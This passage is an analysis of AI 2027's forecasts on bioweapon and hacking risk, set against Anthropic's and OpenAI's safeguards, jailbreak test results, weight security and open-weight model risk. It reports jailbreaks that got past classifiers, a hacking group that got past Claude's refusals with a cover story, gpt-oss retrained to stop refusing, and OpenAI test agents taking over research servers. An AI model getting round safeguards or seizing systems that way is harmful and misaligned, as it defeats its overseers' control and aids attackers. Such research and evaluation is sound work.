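| OpenAI | Hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed (reasoning model) | 83.8% |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI deliberately chose cases that were difficult for its reasoning model. Anthropic didn't expect to block all of the virology test, which leaves out the most hazardous material. The 72.3% figure also points to a drawback of the filter, which would presumably have often blocked honest virologists with similar questions.

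Layered safeguards help because an attacker has to get past all of them. ChatGPT agent's safety training failed on about 12% of the hardest prompts, and OpenAI's two filters together would miss about 20% of dangerous material at the rates in the table. If these failures were independent, about 2.4% of such prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. The true figure could well be higher, because a prompt disguised well enough to get past the model's training may also get past the filters.

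Anthropic also tested an earlier set of classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two jailbreaks on Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They worry that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

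### False alarms and computing costs

Anthropic's first prototype filter blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. Anthropic later reported that the updated version also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had reduced both the share of traffic flagged and the computing power needed. Their new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. It used a fortieth of the computing power of their own baseline, which had used about 50% more than the previous generation of classifiers, so the new system used roughly 1/27 as much as that generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the target questions,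 although experts had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

OpenAI has published less about the burden on honest users. About 35% of what its reasoning model flagged in the hard test set was acceptable, but that set was full of borderline cases. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the equivalent rate for ordinary traffic or the amount of computing required.

### Monitoring, bans and repairs

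Both companies expected some jailbreaks to get through, so they planned for finding and fixing them.

Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It also pays outsiders up to $26,000 to report a universal jailbreak. A skilled person who needs 50 hours to find one would earn up to $520 an hour.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can generate many variations and retrain the classifiers on them. In its test on about 16,000 old prompts, training on the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took less than an hour, though putting one into use can take days. The retraining also increased false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

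OpenAI automatically scans conversations with ChatGPT agent and has people, including experts on biological threats, review the suspicious ones. It bans users who try to create a biological threat, and may report extreme cases to the police. In a trial on two days of conversations by OpenAI's own testers, the reviewers banned every tester who had been active. OpenAI says it has measures to stop banned users from returning under another name, but it has published no test of them.

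Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. Both companies assume that an attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months. Such an attacker would keep losing access as Anthropic fixed each jailbreak.

An attacker who could get all the help they needed in one afternoon would only have to wait for a time when the safeguards failed, and Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker in that case. The companies assume that an attacker would need help over a longer period. The laboratory trial with novices gives that assumption some support, since most participants hadn't finished the main tasks after eight weeks. But a trained biologist might need much less help.

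### Exceptions for researchers, and tests by outsiders

Filters that block dangerous biology will also hinder some vaccine research. Anthropic therefore lifts some of them for organisations after checking by hand that they are legitimate, have good security and have followed its rules. In July 2025, OpenAI was building a similar programme that would give approved customers detailed answers on dual-use research but no help with weapons.

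Attackers could exploit an exemption from the filters by posing as researchers or stealing an approved customer's access key. Anthropic has its contractors watch for leaked keys and can turn the filters back on if it suspects misuse.

Outside testers found flaws in ChatGPT agent's safeguards. OpenAI had 16 people with relevant doctorates test the agent, and 16 of their 179 submissions exceeded the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI says it either fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found three partial flaws in 40 hours, none of which got past every layer of safeguards. It considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

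Anthropic's testers also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it had a fix for each. The fixes are reassuring about those jailbreaks, but they don't show how hard the next one will be to find.

### Why the filters didn't cover hacking

Anthropic's and OpenAI's first filters covered only biology. Neither company's rules required similar filters for hacking, because Anthropic had not yet set a hacking threshold and OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent's hacking ability below High.

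Hacking requests are also harder to sort than biological ones. OpenAI could define a category of biological requests that were "unlikely to have any legitimate use" and block all of them with little effect on honest scientists. In computer security, attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A company's own security tester and a criminal might both ask a model to find a weakness in a server and check whether it lets them in. The difference is whether the server's owner has agreed, and the request may contain no evidence of that.

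If one such request in 1,000 came from an attacker, a filter that blocked them all would stop 999 defenders for every attacker.

This left a gap for GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025. The biological filters had nothing to detect because the campaign involved hacking, and the operators got past Claude's refusal training with a cover story. Account monitoring caught the campaign, but only after some misuse had taken place, as is usual with monitoring.

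OpenBrain's assurance that its model would refuse malicious requests would have failed in the same way. A model doesn't reliably refuse such requests if it turns away people who admit to bad intentions but helps anyone with a good cover story. By mid-2026, however, OpenAI had classifiers for dangerous hacking requests.

### What ASL-3 security protects against

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters or bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing. ASL-3 therefore includes a security standard as well as the measures against misuse.

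Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. The AI Futures Project assumes a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes, which would take 23 days at one megabyte per second. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to need time to make them strict enough to catch most thefts in progress.

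The standard aims to stop criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted attacks by states. It doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic added the exclusion for these employees on 14 May 2025, about a week before it put ASL-3 into effect. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, complained that the company had quietly weakened its security requirements.

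The change matters more if many employees have this access, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many do. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

Anthropic considered the change minor and argued that theft adds little to the danger from amateurs. An amateur is unlikely to steal the weights, but a more capable thief could steal them for some other reason and publish them, which would let amateurs use the model.

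The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet its earlier standard. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic itself judges whether it has followed its policy, as the Obsolete article points out. The article's main complaint is about a different promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4, including tests that would give early warning of it, before reaching ASL-3. By May 2025, Anthropic had published only broad capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024.

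### AI 2027's security forecast

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* uses five security levels from the research organisation RAND. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the attackers at that level from stealing its model weights within two months.

| Level | Attackers the company can stop | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
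| 3 | Major criminal groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

The AI Futures Project predicted that the leading American company would be at level 2 in December 2025 and level 3 in December 2026. It expected level 2 mainly because about 1,000 employees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably worked with the weights, and a company can't easily defend against its own staff.

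Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aims to stop most of the outside attackers at level 3, but doesn't cover the employees with the most access. This puts it between levels 2 and 3, for the reason the AI Futures Project gave. It also doesn't require a 95% chance of success, so even full compliance wouldn't show that Anthropic had reached either level. The forecast for December 2025 looks about right, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

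The AI Futures Project was less accurate about timing. It thought American companies had little reason to improve security in 2025 and expected them to start restricting data leaving their data centres in 2026. Anthropic had begun doing this by May 2025.

It is harder to say whether any company had reached level 3 by the end of 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic still promises in its 2026 policy at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic may have done more than this.

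OpenAI gives too little detail to be placed on the scale. For ChatGPT agent, it mentions access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, but not which attackers these should stop. In summer 2026, OpenAI's own test agents took control of some of its research servers. They didn't copy themselves out, but the incident is a reason to doubt OpenAI's security.

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in early 2027. ASL-3 isn't meant to prevent a theft like that, because the thief is a state that has specifically targeted the company.

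### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without filters, and the developer can't ban users or take the model back. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with published weights might be unable to pass the safeguard tests that ASL-3 requires, because users could probably retrain it to remove its protections.

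OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated the worst that someone could do with it by playing the part of a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They retrained the model to stop refusing, then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no clear loss of general ability.

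On OpenAI's tests, the retrained model did worse overall than o3. It beat o3 on only one biology test, by one point, and did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached High in biology or hacking.

That conclusion is only as reliable as OpenAI's decision to rate o3 below High, because the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's tests. GPT-5's reasoning model also did about as well as o3, but OpenAI rated it High in the same month, even though it has filters and gpt-oss does not.

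OpenAI's other argument for the release was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those other models, so their results probably understate what an attacker could do with them. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little danger, but it also means the existing danger was greater than the scores suggest.

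Removing dangerous material from the training data could in principle protect a model even after its release. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount, so the halving seems to have made little difference.

Filters on a company's best model can help for longer if open models lag further behind, though the lag is only part of the reason. The AI Futures Project expected China's best models, which included DeepSeek's open ones, to stay about six months behind the American leaders. The retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3's release, but this is only one comparison and covers only biology. If the gap is typically four to six months, biological help that a company's filters blocked in late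 2025 would have been available without filters by the middle of 2026.

### What governments tested before release

AI 2027 mentions only that OpenBrain reassured the government about Agent-1. In 2025, two governments were able to test some of the real safeguards themselves.

OpenAI gave early versions of its biological safeguards to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to Britain's AISI. It also showed AISI its internal rules and the reasoning of the model that checks answers, neither of which an ordinary attacker could see. Over four rounds of testing, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it fixed all seven.

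Anthropic also worked with governments on official tests of Opus 4 for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. In their acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues credit the American and British institutes with testing versions of Anthropic's classifiers as well.

This was considerably better than relying on a company's own claims. However, the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models, so its testers could report a problem but not stop a release. OpenAI also chose the questions for the tests of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and all of them were about biology. OpenAI describes no government test of how the agent handled malicious hacking requests. Two months later, GTG-1002 got requests of that kind past Claude's refusals.

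## How the authors graded their warnings, and what a company's rating proves

Writing for the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's chapters for 2025 with what had happened. They judged that bioweapon capabilities "seem on track", because OpenAI had raised its biological rating to High and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3. They considered AI very strong at helping people hack, but found it unclear how well AI hacks on its own.

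The only evidence they gave for the bioweapons verdict was those two ratings. The companies assigned both as precautions, so they are much weaker evidence than a demonstration that a model has the ability. The prediction was also easier to make than it looks, because both companies had warned before April 2025 that their next models might cross these thresholds.

### Verdicts in words, outside the 65% score

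Lifland and Kokotajlo found that, overall, AI progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. To calculate this, they gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The total depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and they didn't want one topic to count for nearly half the score. That gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

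The sentences on hacking and bioweapons contain no figures, so they had no effect on the 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on them in words instead, without a scale or a definition of a miss. They acknowledged that the race between American companies was closer than they had predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine, and that their paragraph on companies' written rules for models was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it. They added no such caveat about bioweapons, although a similar doubt applies there. They also quoted OpenBrain's assurance that Agent-1 would refuse malicious requests, but did not assess it.

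The authors have since revised the score upwards. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo wrote that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario. He also thought the score's lowest component, 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research, was harsh, because the authors had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario. That made the whole forecast for it too high, but the rate of increase was about right. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of AI 2027's pace and used 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may come from dropping some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where results had been disappointing.

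The August update gives no new verdict on bioweapons, but it does comment on hacking. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security is good enough by mid-2026 to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. This partly answers the question they had left open in February, whether AI can hack well on its own, but for the 2026 models rather than the 2025 ones.

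FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) was readier to call the hacking warning a success. The forecaster who wrote it had worked on AI 2027's timelines and found the scenario farfetched at the time. He matched the "good hacker" sentence to Claude Mythos Preview, partly because Anthropic said the model's hacking skill had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The match is good evidence for AI 2027's explanation of where hacking skill comes from but weak evidence for its date, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also limited the model to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public. FutureSearch acknowledges that nobody can measure how many details of a story came true, or how closely.

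### From a rating to an ability

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that Anthropic had upgraded its biological capability level to ASL-3. But ASL-3 is a set of protections, and Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold that requires them.

A reader made much the same complaint in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, writing that the verdict was "compressing a lot of important nuance". He pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, and he quoted OpenAI's expectation that upcoming models would reach High. The OpenAI quotation was out of date, since the company had applied that rating in July 2025, but his point still holds because OpenAI applied it as a precaution.

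How much a rating should change someone's mind depends on how often a company would give the same rating to a model without the ability. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that a model can give terrorists substantial help, and that a company would give this rating to 95% of the models that can. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| The company's practice | Share of harmless models it would also rate | Reader's estimate after the rating |
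|---|---|---|
| Rates a model only on strong proof | 5% | 93% |
| Rates a model whenever it is in doubt | 60% | 51% |
| Rates every new model | 100% | 39% |

The figure in the last row is slightly below 40% only because the company in the example misses a few dangerous models. Such a rating is worthless as evidence. Anthropic's practice was somewhere between the last two rows. It had decided on the stronger protections before it tested Opus 4, but it released Sonnet 4 without them on the same day, so the test results made some difference.

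The two ratings are also not independent confirmations. SecureBio was among the groups that helped Anthropic develop its picture of the threat, and it also tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. If its specialists were too worried, or not worried enough, both companies could have made the same mistake.

The order of the ratings is another reason not to read them as measurements. The espionage campaign and the novice trial suggest that AI became dangerous in hacking before biology. Scott Alexander had expected that order, partly because, as he argued in Astral Codex Ten, hacking needs no laboratory supplies and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. But the biological ratings came first, in May and July 2025, and OpenAI didn't give its first High rating for hacking until February 2026. The ratings came in the opposite order because the companies had different rules for the two dangers,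 and Anthropic had no hacking threshold.

Epoch AI drew the same inference as Lifland and Kokotajlo in its review of a forecasting survey. The survey's question was about OpenAI's rating, and Epoch counted the move to High as a correct answer. But it also concluded that forecasters had been wrong to doubt that models could help non-experts create a threat, since GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". A change of rating doesn't prove that the model has that ability.

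### Should the bioweapons warning count as a hit?

The best argument for counting it is that AI 2027 set a lower threshold than the companies did, since it mentioned only help with design. If the models might have reached the companies' thresholds, that is some evidence that they had passed AI 2027's.

The comparison is imperfect because the companies' thresholds concern novices. A model might teach a beginner the basics and still be no help to a terrorist with a biology degree. But the comparison does show why "precautionary" isn't a complete answer to AI 2027.

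Nobody can run a realistic test of whether a model helps terrorists, so anyone who insists on proof may have to wait for an attack. A forecast meant to help people prepare has arguably done its job if the companies concerned found the danger serious enough to pay for protection. That is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but the companies' precautions don't prove that it was accurate.

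The reader who criticised the verdict had doubts about the underlying evidence. He thought AI might help novices a good deal and still leave them far from dangerous. He saw less evidence that AI helps with laboratory work than with computer work, and little evidence that it helps experts where they get stuck.

The novice trial, published the same month, supported his doubt about laboratory work, but that doubt matters least for a warning about design. His doubt about experts is more damaging, because terrorists who could use a good design would probably have some training, and most of the tests behind the ratings concerned novices. His remaining doubt depends on the meaning of "substantial", which AI 2027 never specified.

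The warning may well be right about planning, but the ratings don't show that it is. Lifland and Kokotajlo would have made a stronger case by citing Anthropic's planning trial or the experts who tried ChatGPT agent.

### What people already expected in early 2025

AI 2027 deserves less credit for this forecast because the companies themselves already expected the event when the scenario was published.

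When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ordinary protections, but noted that the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons and that future models might soon approach or cross the threshold. OpenAI had given a similar warning in its system card for deep research, the tool that later became part of ChatGPT agent. A reader of both warnings could have predicted that a leading company would raise its biological rating within the year.

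They would still have been ahead of most forecasters. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict that year's AI progress, and 421 replied. OpenAI went on to raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the median respondent had given a 30% chance. It also raised its hacking rating from low to medium, for which the survey's forecast was 60%.

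These forecasters took AI seriously. According to Epoch AI, half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Even they thought the biological rating would probably stay where it was, so AI 2027 deserves some credit.

It is harder to say how much credit AI 2027 deserves. Forecasters who give an event a 30% chance aren't proved wrong when it happens once. Some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid admitting that its models had become riskier, so they may have thought the models were more likely to gain the ability than to receive the rating. And AI 2027 came out after the companies' warnings, while the survey began before them.

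A change in OpenAI's definitions makes the forecasters' task look harder in hindsight. When they answered, a model could be rated High either for helping people with basic training create a threat or for enabling an expert to develop a new one. In April 2025, OpenAI moved the second ability up to its Critical level, leaving only the first as grounds for a High rating. OpenAI still raised the rating to High after that change.

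In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described a trade-off between detail and the chance of being right. The team tried to give what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines and government involvement, then added specific details that it knew were individually unlikely. The bioweapons sentence is a vague detail. "Substantial help" covers so many outcomes that the forecast was fairly likely to come true in some sense, so it deserves less credit if it does.

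The AI Futures Project took more of a risk on hacking than on bioweapons, so its success there is more impressive. It forecast a Cybench score of 80% for the end of 2025, while the survey's median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Cybench was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks on which the median forecaster was badly wrong. The best score was only about 35 to 40% when both forecasts were made, so the project can't have relied on much that the other forecasters didn't know.

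### Why a company might want a danger rating, or avoid one

A company's rating is even weaker evidence than the table suggests if companies exaggerate danger to attract attention, but stronger if they play it down, because they would then give the rating only when they had to.

A danger rating could work as advertising, because it signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful, and a newspaper may drop the company's caveats, as Fortune did in its headline about ChatGPT agent. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had to pay for protections that annoy customers by blocking some legitimate requests. A company that only wanted publicity could have called its model dangerous without adding those protections.

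The forecasters had mostly worried about the opposite problem. Many thought companies would be reluctant to publish a high Cybench score, because it would suggest an ability to attack and bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the forecasts were too low. Anthropic did publish its high scores. Scrutiny may still be a drawback, but a good score also helps to sell a model to people who defend computer systems, and this seems to have mattered more.

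Biology is different because no honest customer would buy a model for its ability to help make weapons. The wish to avoid blame may matter more than advertising. If someone used an unprotected model in an attack, its developer would have to explain why it had dismissed the risk, so a company has a reason to apply the rating early even if it privately thinks the danger is small. OpenAI may have felt this pressure more strongly after Anthropic acted, because it would have looked careless if it didn't follow, but there is no direct evidence of this.

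Anthropic gave another reason, which has little to do with publicity or danger. It expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to have faults and wanted to start finding them. It is sensible for a company to take precautions before it needs them, but the date it starts is weak evidence of when the danger will arrive.

The companies seem to have had more reasons to rate their models before the ability was certain than to wait, but these motives don't point to a large exaggeration.

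### Early ratings and a missing model

The ratings also came earlier than "on track" implies. The scenario dated Agent-1 to the end of 2025, 39 weeks after publication. Anthropic applied ASL-3 about seven weeks after publication, and OpenAI applied its High rating after 15 weeks. On the scale that Lifland and Kokotajlo used for their other predictions, Anthropic's rating would have come at 5.6 times the scenario's pace and OpenAI's at 2.6 times, while overall progress that year ran at about 0.65 times.

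Biological ability is unlikely to have advanced much faster than expected while almost everything else was late or roughly on time. More likely, the models were already close to the thresholds in April 2025, and doubt about whether they had crossed them was enough to trigger the ratings. Strictly speaking, an early arrival doesn't contradict AI 2027, which says that Agent-1 has these abilities, not that earlier models lack them. But if the abilities existed by the spring, AI 2027 was describing the present more than forecasting the end of the year.

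The rated models were also public from the start, unlike Agent-1. One reader estimated that the public now gets the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff, and one of the scenario's authors agreed in the comments under the AI Futures Project's grading. This short gap makes the safeguards more urgent than in the story, where OpenBrain has months to find out what Agent-1 can do before strangers start trying to jailbreak it.

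The difference in computing power is larger. The fictional Agent-1 took four times as much computing to train as its predecessor, Agent-0. The AI Futures Project estimated that by the end of 2025 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, before AI 2027 was published. Even if GPT-4.5 had used as much computing as Agent-0, the largest real run would have been only about a quarter the size of Agent-1's. The project stresses that its estimate is extremely uncertain because companies say so little about their training.

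Another reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if no Agent-1 existed yet. He read the project's graph to mean that Agent-1 should succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person between a week and a month, and he thought no real model was close to that.

The authors could fairly reply that the warning was about two abilities, and that it doesn't matter which model had them. Companies can also improve a model without a bigger initial training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably all built on the same base model, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If so, GPT-5 got a higher biological rating than GPT-4o because of what OpenAI did after the initial training run.

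AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as the most expensive AI in the world, which only a company with enormous new data centres could build. But if much smaller training runs were enough for these abilities, as the reply implies, more developers can reach them, including some that publish their models' weights.
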